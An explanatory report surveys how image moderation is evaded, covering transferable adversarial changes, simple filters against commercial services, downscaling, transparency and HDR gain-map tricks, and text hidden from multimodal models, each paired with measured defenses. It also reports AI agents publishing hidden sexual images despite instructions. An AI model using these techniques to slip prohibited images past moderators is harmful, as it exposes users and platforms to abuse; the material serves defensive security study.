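The sign of the gradient is +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel changes by the same amount. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

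Goodfellow and colleagues altered pictures of digits in a single step, and one neural network misclassified 89.4% of them. Training the network on digits with random noise hardly helped: it still misclassified 86% of altered digits after training with one kind of noise and 90% with another. Training it on deliberately altered digits lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

The sum is exact only for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. Their argument assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that in practice they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. So linearity does not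 fully explain why the method works on neural networks.

### Why a change made for one model can work on another

Platforms don't usually publish their classifiers' weights, so an attacker can calculate the changes on a substitute model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also mislead the platform's classifier.

Suppose the site's classifier has weights of the same size as the substitute's, but with the opposite sign at some pixels. A change made for the substitute then lowers the site's total at pixels where the signs agree and raises it where they differ. If the signs agree at 75% of the pixels, one step lowers the total by (7,500 − 2,500) × 0.0002, or 1.

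| Pixels where the signs agree | Fall in the site's total per step | Steps before the knife photo passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | It never passes |

Even partial agreement is enough if the attacker makes a larger change, though a larger change is easier to see.

Researchers disagree about why the same changes to a picture can fool separately trained models. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues the suggestion that the weakness comes from the data, because pictures contain fragile patterns that help to predict the label and different models learn the same ones. The survey also notes that it was easy to find changes that fooled other models, but changes aimed at a particular wrong label rarely produced that label on another model. Someone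 evading a moderator needs a particular wrong label, "allowed", but if the classifier has only two labels, any error on a prohibited picture produces it.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, measured how much worse attacks transfer when the substitute model differs from the target. They trained 72 models to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The models differed in the source of their training pictures (Google's or Bing's image search), their architecture (how the network's layers are arranged) and the balance between the two classes. The researchers then used each model as the substitute in attacks on every model with the same task, with seven methods of calculating the changes to the pictures.

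Architecture mattered most. The attacks did much better when the substitute and target models shared an architecture, even if they were trained on pictures from different sources. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost never worked. One method designed for transfer did best in most cases.

The evidence on data sources is weaker. The closest analysis compared attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. The direction made a difference for men and women. But this doesn't measure how much using a different data source from the target's weakens an attack, because the sources differed in both directions.

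It was easier to make a model mistake the minority class for the majority class than the reverse. When only 20% of a target model's training pictures showed men, for example, it was easy to make the model mistake men for women and very hard to make it mistake women for men. Forbidden pictures are often the minority in moderation data, so an attacker who wants them classified as allowed may be working in the easier direction. Attacks also transferred better on telling men from women, the task the models found hardest, than on telling bicycles from motorbikes. Many moderation tasks are also hard, so attacks on them may transfer well too.

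The networks were fairly small and only had to choose between two classes, and the researchers allowed quite visible changes to the pictures. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied the same comparisons of data and architecture to software that detects faked media.

Alecci and colleagues also tried six plain alterations, such as blur and greyscale, that require no substitute model. These were more effective than the calculated attacks in 24% to 30% of one-to-one comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the substitute and target models had different architectures. The researchers call plain alterations "solid" techniques, but they also report that these generally had little effect on the models tested. The plain alterations often did better because the calculated attacks had transferred badly.

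### What shrinking and compression erase

A calculated change also has to survive preprocessing. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels from a brightness of 120 to 121, 119, 121 and 119. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging each block of four, the result is still 120. Other scaling methods keep only one pixel from each block, so changes to the other pixels are lost. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, including many of these changes.

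Sitawarin and colleagues reported the sevenfold loss for black-box attacks that use only the classifier's verdicts. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one such method. It starts with a heavily altered picture that the classifier gets wrong, then gradually moves it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The attack is more successful the less alteration remains at the end.

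The table shows the average alteration remaining in tests of a later attack of this kind. The researchers measured it as the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping the edges | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Shrinking, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
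| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Preprocessing gives much less protection once the attacker knows what it is. Against cropping and the simplest kind of shrinking, an attack that accounts for the step works almost as well as it would without the step. It works even better against JPEG compression, perhaps because rounding can enlarge a change that is just big enough to alter which way a value rounds. Compression by a neural network still gives some protection. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack.

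They also showed how to work out hidden preprocessing from verdicts alone. They first searched for two almost identical pictures that received different verdicts, so that nearly any further change would alter at least one verdict. Then they guessed a preprocessing step and changed both pictures in a way the step would erase. If neither verdict changed over repeated tries, the guess was probably right.

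The researchers tested this on publicly hosted models whose real settings they could look up. Identifying the cropping took about 50 queries, JPEG compression 70, and resizing 632, or about 50 if the attacker considered only common sizes. On a moderated site, though, one of the two pictures would always be classified as forbidden, so the search could get the attacker's account banned.

### Inferring the preprocessing from harmless questions

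An attacker can avoid that risk when the model answers in words. Many multimodal models cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) gave such models pictures of grids of coloured squares and asked for the size of the grid. When the squares line up with the patches, each patch contains only one colour, and all the edges fall between patches. The models then often miscount, although people can see the grid clearly.

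If the patches are 20 pixels wide, the mistakes peak when the squares are 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The spacing between these peaks therefore gives the patch size.

Some systems hide this pattern because they resize every picture to the same dimensions, so a grid with larger squares shrinks more. Hu and colleagues restored the pattern by placing each grid in the corner of a black canvas whose size stayed the same:

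spacing of the peaks = patch size × canvas size / size after resizing

With 20-pixel patches and an 800-pixel canvas that the system shrinks to 400 pixels, the peaks are 20 × 800 / 400 = 40 pixels apart. This spacing gives only the ratio of the resized picture's size to the patch's size, here 20 to 1. To find the resized picture's actual size, the researchers resized pictures to each likely size before submitting them and checked which size changed the model's answers least.

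Researchers inferred the patch sizes of several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and how GPT-4o resizes pictures. They could check their method only on open models, whose settings are published. A small version of the test costs $10 to $50 and uses no pictures that break any rules.

Hu and colleagues then used what they had learned in a transfer attack meant to make a model report a chosen wrong object. The success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. These gains are much smaller than those in the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, probably because the ordinary version of this attack already optimizes its changes on randomly cropped pictures, which makes them less sensitive to preprocessing.

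A moderator that returns only scores can't count squares, so the grid test wouldn't work on it directly. A moderator built on a general model may share that model's preprocessing, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Plain filters against commercial services

In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci and colleagues tested simple alterations again, this time on real moderation services. They sent about 600,000 queries to the image services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, using seven filters: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, greyscale, swapped colour channels and colour inversion.

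Colour inversion subtracts each pixel's red, green and blue values from 255. A light orange pixel with values of 240, 180 and 120 becomes a dark blue one with values of 15, 75 and 135. The "salt and pepper" noise filter replaces random pixels with black or white ones.

All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. Before any alteration, Amazon's service flagged 962 of them, Google's 985 and OpenAI's 912. The table gives the share of these flagged images that passed after each alteration.

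| Filter | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Colour inversion got 423 of the 962 images past Amazon's service. The reversal of light and dark probably matters more than the unusual colours, which can't be the whole reason because greyscale and swapped channels changed few of the service's classifications.

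Alecci and colleagues used a similarity measure to avoid counting pictures that the noise had hidden. The measure compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 if they are identical. For each image, they used the strongest tested noise that kept the similarity at 0.6 or above. Unlike the random one-step changes, which had almost no effect on the toy classifier, this noise replaces pixels outright and so destroys part of the evidence.

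The researchers counted an image as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any label, or if Google's rated a category "likely" or "very likely". The comparison between the services depends partly on these rules. Amazon and Google also publish too little about their models for the test to show whether newer, general-purpose models resist filters better than older classifiers.

Only OpenAI's service, which is free, was tested on other kinds of content. Inversion changed 34.66% of its "unsafe" verdicts on the UnsafeBench images and 21.47% of those on a collection of memes. Greyscale and swapped channels each changed between 14% and 17% of the verdicts in both collections, far more than they did for pornography. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm was the easiest category to get past the service, followed by sexual content. Violence was the hardest at most levels of similarity.

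One possible reason for the difference is that these images had lower initial scores. If an image scores just above the threshold, almost any alteration may push it below. Some harmless images just below the threshold would probably move above it too, but the study counts only images that the service initially flagged, so it misses these changes. An attack success rate of 15% therefore doesn't mean that greyscale lowers scores in general, though it may still get an attacker's borderline picture through.

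The meme results are even harder to interpret. Before any alteration, the service flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes (11.5%). The collection is meant to test hate detection, but OpenAI's service doesn't check pictures for hate, and the researchers submitted the memes without separate text. The service must have flagged those 1,337 for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The paper treats the results as evidence about hateful memes whose meaning depends on words and picture together, but the results can't show how well the service recognises that kind of hate.

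Alecci and colleagues also looked for the weakest alteration that would get each pornographic image past OpenAI's service. Every flagged image passed at some strength of ordinary random noise, and 99.56% passed with salt-and-pepper noise. The two kinds of blur got 86% and 89% of the images through. The test did not limit how much an altered image could differ from the original, so some of the images that passed may have been too damaged to recognise. Still, with each kind of noise, half of the images that passed needed no more than about 40% of the maximum strength tested.

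The similarity scores don't measure how much people could still see, and the researchers didn't test the images on viewers. One picture with a score of 0.6 may be clear while another with the same score is spoiled. The researchers set no similarity limit for inversion, greyscale or swapped colour channels. A greyscale photo looks normal, while most viewers would recognise an inverted one but find it odd. An attacker can apply any of these filters to thousands of pictures automatically, with very little effort.

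### Calculated changes against current systems

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculated changes can transfer well to commercial systems, including nudity detectors. The researchers used only public models as substitutes and a basic method about ten years old. Attackers without access to the model may therefore have better options than filters, despite the poor transfer between architectures in 2023.

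Many image models summarise a picture as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The researchers targeted this list instead of aiming directly at the label "allowed". They altered each forbidden picture until several substitute models gave it a list close to that of a harmless picture, such as one of a toy, while limiting how much any pixel could change. People still saw the original subject.

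Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit images that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98%. They made ten altered versions of each, 100 in total. Both detectors classified the altered pictures as neutral, with average confidence just over 90%.

Three image generators refused to redraw any of the ten originals as cartoons but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. The researchers checked the cartoons and found them still explicit. Google's generator, one of the three, also refuses to depict public figures, but it accepted 86 of 100 altered photos of them. The safety check evidently relied on the altered summary, while the part that draws the new picture relied more on the visible content. These acceptance rates are for requests to a generator, so only the results for the nudity detectors directly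 test the screening of uploads.

Transfer may have worked so much better than in 2023 for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues varied the picture during the calculation and used several substitutes at once, so the changes had to work on all of them. They also suggest that the changes contain some of the content they imitate. When they started from random pixels and aimed for the summary of a short phrase about a man smoking, the result contained a faint figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. A pattern like this doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. It can also survive some preprocessing, since a screenshot of an altered picture still misled reverse image search.

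The nudity test used only ten original images, and the 100 versions aren't independent. In a related test, where altered pictures made models mistake one public figure for another, halving the permitted change brought the success rate close to zero. Pictures with prominent text were also harder to disguise, probably because the models could read the words.

Attentive viewers may notice a grainy pattern in the altered pictures, especially at high resolution, and the models can detect it too. Zhang and colleagues showed three AI assistants a picture of a woman beside its altered version. The assistants described the pictures as showing two different people, but when asked which one had been manipulated, they correctly identified it by its visible noise.

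## How can one image file show different pictures to people and machines?

Someone can make an image file that shows people a knife but gives the classifier a picture of a loaf of bread. Such files exploit the way software shrinks pictures, handles transparent pixels or ignores data meant for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens. These are all pipeline attacks, because "bread" is the correct label for the picture the classifier receives. A filter or a calculated pattern, by contrast, leaves the knife in the classifier's copy of the photo.

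### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Suppose a program shrinks a greyscale picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each block of four by four pixels must become a single pixel. The fastest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15.

In a pale part of the picture, every pixel has a brightness of 200 out of 255. The attacker changes only the pixel that the program will keep:

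```
200  200  200  200
200   20  200  200
200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200
```

People see a pale block with a dark speck at full size, but the whole block becomes one nearly black pixel in the small picture. An attacker who sets one pixel in every block determines the entire small picture and leaves 94% of the large one unchanged.

A phone photo gives the attacker even more room, because a program that shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels in this way uses only about 0.4% of its pixels.

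*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) automated the attack. Its software searches for the smallest change to a large picture that makes the shrunken copy match one the attacker chose. In the main example, people see a sheep while the classifier receives a picture of a wolf. The attack worked on the default scaling methods of three popular software kits for building AI models.

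The researchers also tested the attack on four commercial image-recognition services whose scaling methods were secret. They inferred each service's method and image size from its responses to test pictures, which took at most a few minutes. Then they hid a sheep in each of 935 photos of other subjects. The services of Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba returned "sheep" or "goat" as the top result for every photo. Microsoft's service returned a list of tags, which included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the photos.

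These services name the objects in a picture. Xiao and colleagues mention content moderation as a likely target, but they didn't test a moderator.

The attack has limits. If the original is only slightly larger than the small copy, shrinking skips too few pixels to hide the change. Strong contrast also makes the change visible, so a black picture hidden in a white one leaves dots. Cropping or blurring the upload before shrinking it can also spoil the hidden picture, unless the attacker knows about that step and allows for it.

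Websites, messengers and social networks often shrink pictures too, as TU Braunschweig (2020) points out. The shrinking can spoil the attack, but attackers can also exploit it. Xiao and colleagues describe a picture that looks harmless at its original size and becomes an advert for illegal drugs when a phone's browser shrinks it.

### Why some pixels count and others don't

One image file can show different pictures to people and machines because of how scaling methods choose pixels. For each pixel of the small picture, the program places a window over part of the original and combines the pixels inside it. It then moves the window by a fixed step. If the step is longer than the window is wide, the program skips the pixels between windows.

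Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels that shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six pixels have no effect on the result, so an attacker can leave them unchanged.

For a picture that shrinks equally in both directions, the share of pixels that count is limited by two numbers:

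share of pixels that count ≤ (window width / step)²

The table shows what happened in the researchers' example when the step was four pixels.

| Window width | Largest share of pixels that count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6% | The hidden picture isn't visible at full size |
| 2 pixels | 25% | People can see the hidden picture |
| 4 pixels | 100% | The attack fails |

An attacker usually can't change the window but can lengthen the step by uploading a larger picture. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in pictures manipulated for three image libraries. With two of the libraries, people missed most of the hidden pictures once the original was more than five times as wide as the small copy. A phone photo is easily wide enough. The third library, Pillow, widens its window as the step grows, except in its simplest method. With the wider windows, people always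 noticed the hidden picture.

### Averaging and other repairs

A program can avoid the problem by averaging all the pixels in each block. For the block with the dark speck, the result is

(15 × 200 + 20) / 16 = 188.75

The new pixel is slightly darker than 200 but still pale. To bring the average down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, and people would see that. The planted picture can't differ much from the visible one because every pixel now contributes equally to both.

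In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) measured how much a safer scaling method helps. He hid a small photo in each of 1,000 large ones by changing about 9% of the pixels. The default method computed each new pixel from only four original pixels. Antialiasing, the safer method, blends many more pixels and gave very different results.

| Photos and scaling method | Classifier names the visible photo correctly | Classifier names the hidden photo correctly |
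|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, default | 86.9% | – |
| Manipulated, default | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered, antialiasing | 85.0% | – |
| Manipulated, antialiasing | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Without the antialiasing defence, the classifier recognised the hidden photos about as often as it recognises ordinary ones. Antialiasing almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly. It can also be far slower on large pictures.

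Lohn then gave the same manipulated photos to a classifier that takes pictures of a different size. The classifier never gave the hidden photo as its top answer, but its accuracy on the visible photos fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because some of the planted pixels remained after resizing. Someone evading moderation only needs the classifier to misidentify the visible photo, so even an attack aimed at the wrong size might succeed. Lohn also made one file that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at one classifier's size and a boat at another's.

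Averaging leaves faint traces of the planted pixels, which sometimes still caused a wrong label in tests by Quiring and colleagues. They therefore developed a filter that repairs the picture before it shrinks. The filter finds the pixels that the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of the surrounding pixels. In the example, nearly all the neighbours have a brightness of 200, so the speck becomes 200 again. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood to control the median, and the damage would be obvious. The filter works with any scaling method but takes longer the more the picture has to shrink.

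To detect attacks as well as block them, Xiao and colleagues suggested comparing an image's range of brightness before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.50 for their sheep-and-wolf image and 0.96 for the unaltered sheep.

In 2023, Quiring and colleagues developed more reliable detectors. One kind looks for the regular spacing of the planted pixels, which stands out when software breaks the picture down into repeating patterns. Another examines the pixels themselves, based on which ones the scaling method will read. Both kinds detected 99% to 100% of the files when an attack replaced the whole small picture. When it changed only a small area, the first kind detected 90% and the second at least 75%. Attackers who knew about the detectors could evade the first kind, but the second remained effective, so the researchers recommend using both.

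### What can still disappear

Averaging prevents an attacker from planting a picture, but it can still erase details. Two neighbouring pixels with a brightness of 120 average to 120, and so do two with values of 180 and 60. Someone could draw a mark on a grey wall in fine light and dark stripes, and shrinking the picture by half would turn the mark into plain grey.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of pictures that look different at full size but become bit-for-bit identical after shrinking. In one pair, one picture has three marks and the other has two. In another, people see a 3 in one picture and an 8 in the other. A model that receives only the shrunken version can only guess which picture it came from, however long it reasons. The researchers compared the model's outputs for the two pictures in each of 18 pairs and found no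 difference.

They examined 20 combinations of model and picture size, all using a common scaling method called bicubic. They could construct pairs for 17, all of which shrank the picture by a whole-number factor such as two or three, and proved that their construction couldn't work for the other three. Plain averaging was also vulnerable, erasing some visible differences at every ratio for which they could reproduce the software's arithmetic exactly.

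This qualifies the earlier defences without contradicting them. Quiring and colleagues set out to stop a chosen picture from appearing in the small copy. In the new pairs, something that people can see disappears from the small copy instead, and the rest of the copy looks normal. A site with a safe scaling method could in principle still miss a threat written in fine stripes.

Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to measure what models can see, not to evade moderation, and didn't test them on a moderator. They found the effect hard to produce in ordinary pictures. None of their 200 test images had dimensions that would shrink by a whole-number factor. After resizing all the images so that they would, the researchers could construct pairs from 48, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Saving a picture again as a JPEG normally breaks the exact match, though a classifier may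 still be unable to read the faint remains of a mark.

Image sizes that suit the attack are rare, but that isn't much protection because an attacker can choose the size of an upload. A better defense is to avoid shrinking the picture and give it to the model at its original resolution, perhaps in several pieces.

### Transparent pixels

A file can also show two pictures at the same size. PNG files and some other formats can store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, along with its red, green and blue values. Alpha runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for solid. A browser uses it to blend the picture with the page behind it:

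brightness on screen = alpha × stored brightness + (1 − alpha) × background brightness

Here 0 is black and 1 is white. Many programs that prepare pictures for a model drop the alpha values and keep the stored colours. The table compares the results for four pixels on a white page.

| Stored brightness | Alpha | What people see | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 (black) | 0 (black) |
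| 0 | 0 | 1 (white) | 0 (black) |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 (dark grey) | 0.4 (dark grey) |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 (light grey) | 0.4 (dark grey) |

People see four different pixels, while the model receives two pairs of identical pixels. Across a whole image, the stored colours can show bread while the blended colours show a knife.

In *AlphaDog* (2025), Xia and Chen examined how 100 image-recognition systems handle transparency. They read the code of 80 open-source models and tested 20 online services. Ninety-eight of the systems dropped the alpha channel, which is the full set of alpha (transparency) values. The other two, both from Google, blended the picture with a fixed background.

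The researchers made 6,500 attack images, including 500 specifically for the two Google systems. They report that the attack succeeded every time a system accepted the file format. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 and ChatGPT read it as 75. All twenty volunteers who looked at images from the collection saw only the picture meant for people.

In most of these examples, people see something harmless while the model receives something false or alarming. An attacker evading moderation would use the same mechanism in reverse, so that people see the prohibited image and the model receives a harmless one. Some video formats also store transparency, and the same mismatch can mislead software that detects objects in videos.

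The arithmetic restricts which pictures an attacker can combine. Blending with white can only lighten a pixel, so the model's picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one at every point. A pixel has only one alpha value for all three colours, so the attack can't turn red into green. It works only on greyscale pictures or on grey areas of colour ones, such as the number on a road sign. The file format must also support transparency, which rules out ordinary JPEGs.

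Even then, the result depends on the background colour. Most browsers use white, but some desktop picture viewers use grey, which can reveal traces of the other picture.

A moderation system can address this by blending the picture with the background people will see before analysing it. Using a different background can leave the problem in place. The second pixel in the table is white on a white page but black on a black one, so a system that blends with black still receives the wrong picture if the page is white. A site with both a light and a dark mode would have to check the picture against both backgrounds. Alternatively, it could blend each upload once, discard the alpha values and show people the same solid copy that it checks, but stickers and logos would then lose their transparent backgrounds.

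Xia and Chen propose a detector for sites that want to keep transparency. It blends each file with 256 shades of grey and compares the range of brightness in each result with that of the stored colours. It flags the file if fewer than 5% of the pixels overlap in brightness. It correctly classified all 1,000 ordinary PNGs and all 1,000 attack images.

That result may not hold for every kind of picture. If a thin black logo covers 3% of a picture and the file stores the transparent area as black too, the stored picture is entirely black, but 97% of it looks white on a white page. The two versions overlap in only 3% of the picture, so the detector might flag a harmless logo.

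### A second layer for HDR screens

HDR photos can combine two pictures in full colour. Many of them contain an ordinary picture, called the base, and a second layer, called a gain map, which specifies how much an HDR screen should brighten or darken each part of the base. Older software ignores the map and displays the base.

Leaving out some small constants, the calculation is

brightness on an HDR screen = base brightness × 2^gain

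A gain of 1 doubles the brightness, a gain of −1 halves it and a gain of 0 leaves it unchanged. In a normal photo of a lamp, the bulb might have a gain of 1 and the wall behind it a gain of 0, so both versions show the same lamp. But the calculation also allows the two versions to show different pictures.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, which the moderator reads | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
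| Gain | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| HDR version, which people see | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The light pixel is now dark and the dark one is now light. The format allows separate gains for red, green and blue, so the two pictures can have entirely different colours. It also works in JPEGs, the most common format for photos.

Others had already published files that showed a different picture on HDR screens. Shen and colleagues studied what this means for moderation. In November 2026 they reported testing six commercial moderation services and nine multimodal models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 100 sexual images, which they also converted into transparency attacks with Xia and Chen's method.

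| | Image shown directly | Transparency attack | Gain-map attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six moderation services | All six detected all 100 | Five detected none, one detected all 100 | All six detected none |
| Nine multimodal models | All nine detected all 100 | Eight detected all 100, one detected none | All nine detected none |

Only Tencent's moderation service caught the transparency attack. Of the nine multimodal models, only xAI's Grok 4.7 missed it. The other eight probably blend transparent pixels before they analyse a picture, whereas ChatGPT dropped the alpha channel in Xia and Chen's earlier tests. The moderation services seem to have changed less. Xia and Chen had reported the problem to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and received replies suggesting that work was under way, but all three companies' moderation services still missed every image in 2026.

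Google's result is puzzling, because Xia and Chen had found that its image service blended pictures with white, which should have revealed the sexual image. Google may have changed the service since then, or one of the two studies may be wrong about how it works. The loss of colour doesn't explain the misses, because all six services had detected greyscale versions of the same images.

### Why the results are all or nothing

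Almost every figure in that table is 0 or 100%, which is unusual for attacks on classifiers. Filters and calculated patterns make a picture harder to classify, so only some of the altered pictures get through. With these files, the picture that people see doesn't affect the result if the software never reads it.

All 100 colour files in the gain-map attack had the same harmless photo as their base, and the researchers confirmed that making the files left the base unchanged. A service that read only the base therefore received the same picture 100 times and gave the same answer each time, so testing more files would have added very little. In effect, the test checked whether each of the 15 systems takes the second layer into account, and none did.

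The same reasoning applies to Xia and Chen's 6,500 images. The useful finding is that 98 of 100 systems dropped the alpha channel, because the attack succeeds almost automatically when a system does that.

Shen and colleagues chose 100 images that all six services flagged when the sexual content was shown directly, both in the original and in ordinary copies of the HDR versions. This was sensible, because any miss must then come from the file's structure and not from a weak classifier. But it also guaranteed the services' perfect scores on the direct images, so those scores do not measure their accuracy. The nine multimodal models had no part in the selection, so their perfect scores are more informative, though the images were probably easy.

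The test measures what happens when a system receives the complete file. On a real platform, the second layer has to survive the upload, and viewers need software and a screen that use it. More platforms now keep the layer. Instagram and Threads, for example, support HDR photos. But a viewer's screen may apply only part of the gain map and show a mixture of the two pictures, depending on the device, the screen's brightness and the light in the room. An attack with a 100% success rate against the moderator may therefore show the forbidden picture to a much smaller share of users.

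### Could a more capable model notice?

A model can't see a layer that the software has left out, but it may be able to find the layer if it can inspect the file. Shen and colleagues tested this with five AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks. They asked each agent to do jobs such as preparing a newsletter or updating a product catalogue, and to use only pictures suitable for a general audience. Some of the pictures showed sexual content on HDR screens.

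Three of the agents published the unsuitable picture in all 120 cases. Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 118. In the other two, it noticed that the files were unusually large, examined the gain map and found the hidden content. Some agents checked the pictures a second time, but this didn't help because they generally checked only the base.

DeepSeek's agent resisted 82 of the 120 attacks. It repeatedly reconsidered whether the pictures were suitable and looked through the data stored in the files. This took an average of 7.8 minutes per case, while the other agents took about a minute. That delay might be acceptable for a newsletter, but a platform that receives thousands of photos a minute would do better to read the second layer routinely.

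### Checking both pictures

The simplest repair is to remove the gain map from every upload, but users then lose the brighter highlights in their genuine HDR photos.

A platform that wants to keep HDR can have its classifier check both the base image and the reconstructed HDR image. A classifier that would recognise the forbidden picture if given it directly should also recognise it here. This means processing two pictures instead of one for each HDR upload.

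Shen and colleagues went further and compared the two versions with each other. Their method first removes broad differences in brightness, leaving mainly shapes and colour contrasts, because an HDR version is supposed to be brighter in places and a direct comparison of pixel values would flag many genuine photos. It then compares the two versions area by area and scores the whole file by the largest disagreement. A changed price or email address covers only a small part of a picture, so it would hardly affect an average.

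The method flagged all 600 attack files, including greyscale files and files that replaced the whole picture or changed only a small area. It also wrongly flagged one of 134 genuine HDR photos taken with eight phone models. The researchers then tried to evade the check by altering text, and only one of 100 attempts succeeded.

The false positive rate in this test was about 0.75%, which would mean roughly 7,500 false alarms per million HDR photos. But the test used only 134 photos, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 4%. The photos also came straight from the camera, and heavily edited HDR photos might differ more from their base.

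False alarms matter less here than for most moderation tools, because a platform doesn't have to delete a flagged photo or punish the person who posted it. Once the classifier has passed the base image, the platform can remove the gain map and publish the base alone. A genuine photo then loses only some of its brightness.

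## Do multimodal models close the gap left by separate text readers?

If OCR misreads "you useless turnip" as "you uscless tumip", a text classifier can't recover the insult. A multimodal model processes the image directly, so there is no transcript for an attacker to corrupt. But the model still has to make out the words and judge them, and it can fail at either.

Captcha-style lettering is a pipeline attack when it defeats OCR, but a model attack when a multimodal model receives it and misses it. A better model can't detect content it never receives, such as the second picture in the HDR files that Shen and colleagues tested, or text so small that it disappears when the service shrinks the upload.

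### How small text gets lost

In many multimodal models, an image encoder turns each square patch of a picture into a list of numbers, which the rest of the model processes much as it processes text tokens. According to *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), the patches are 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen.

Processing more patches takes more computing power, so services limit the number. Recent Claude models shrink a phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 2,212 by 1,659. This reduces letters 10 pixels tall in the upload to 5.5 pixels, a fifth of the height of a patch. One patch may contain parts of several letters and some background, all represented by a single list of numbers.

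Vohra and Xu tested whether seven recent models could read random five-character codes printed in different sizes. On the smallest pictures, letters 6 pixels tall were enough for every model to read at least half the codes. To read half the codes on pictures of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels tall and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13. No model read any code correctly when the letters were less than half the size it needed. The codes were black on white with a red ring around them, so text in an ordinary photo would probably have to be larger.

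A site can recover much of the detail by cutting a large photo into tiles and sending them along with an overview. Using up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 percentage points on questions about small details in real photos.

The two OpenAI models in the study keep large pictures at full size by default but reject any that need more than 30,000 patches. The site then receives an error instead of an answer. If its software treats the error as "nothing found", it will publish the picture unchecked.

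### Faint text and text made of scenery

The model can miss large letters too if they are nearly as bright as the background. With letters at a brightness of 196 on a background of 200, a patch containing part of a letter has almost the same pixel values as an empty one, so the encoder may turn both into nearly the same list of numbers.

An image generator can also draw a forest in which light and dark trees spell out a word. People can often read the word by squinting or stepping back, which blurs the leaves but keeps the letters visible. The table shows how this works for two rows of pixels.

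| | Brightness of four neighbouring pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a letter | 40, 160, 40, 160 | 100 |
| Outside the letter | 100, 220, 100, 220 | 160 |

Neighbouring pixels differ by 120, while the letter differs from its surroundings by only 60 on average. Blurring or shrinking the picture removes the differences between neighbouring pixels but keeps the average difference between the letter and its surroundings.

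Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, examined how much hidden text an open model's encoder retains. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model.) They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored up to 0.98 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but at identifying the character they scored at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters.

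Blurring the pictures without changing the number of patches raised the model's reading score from 26 to 39 out of 100. Fine texture therefore explains part of the problem, though the number of patches may also matter.

### Nine ways to hide text from a moderator

*Making MLLMs Blind* describes SmuggleBench, a collection of 1,700 images that is the broadest test of these weaknesses in moderation. The researchers used software to group a very large set of suspicious images from the web, and experts reduced the groups to nine techniques. The researchers took 1,100 of the test images from the web and made the other 600, which all contain faint text or text formed by a generated scene. They kept an image only if at least two of three checkers agreed on what it said.

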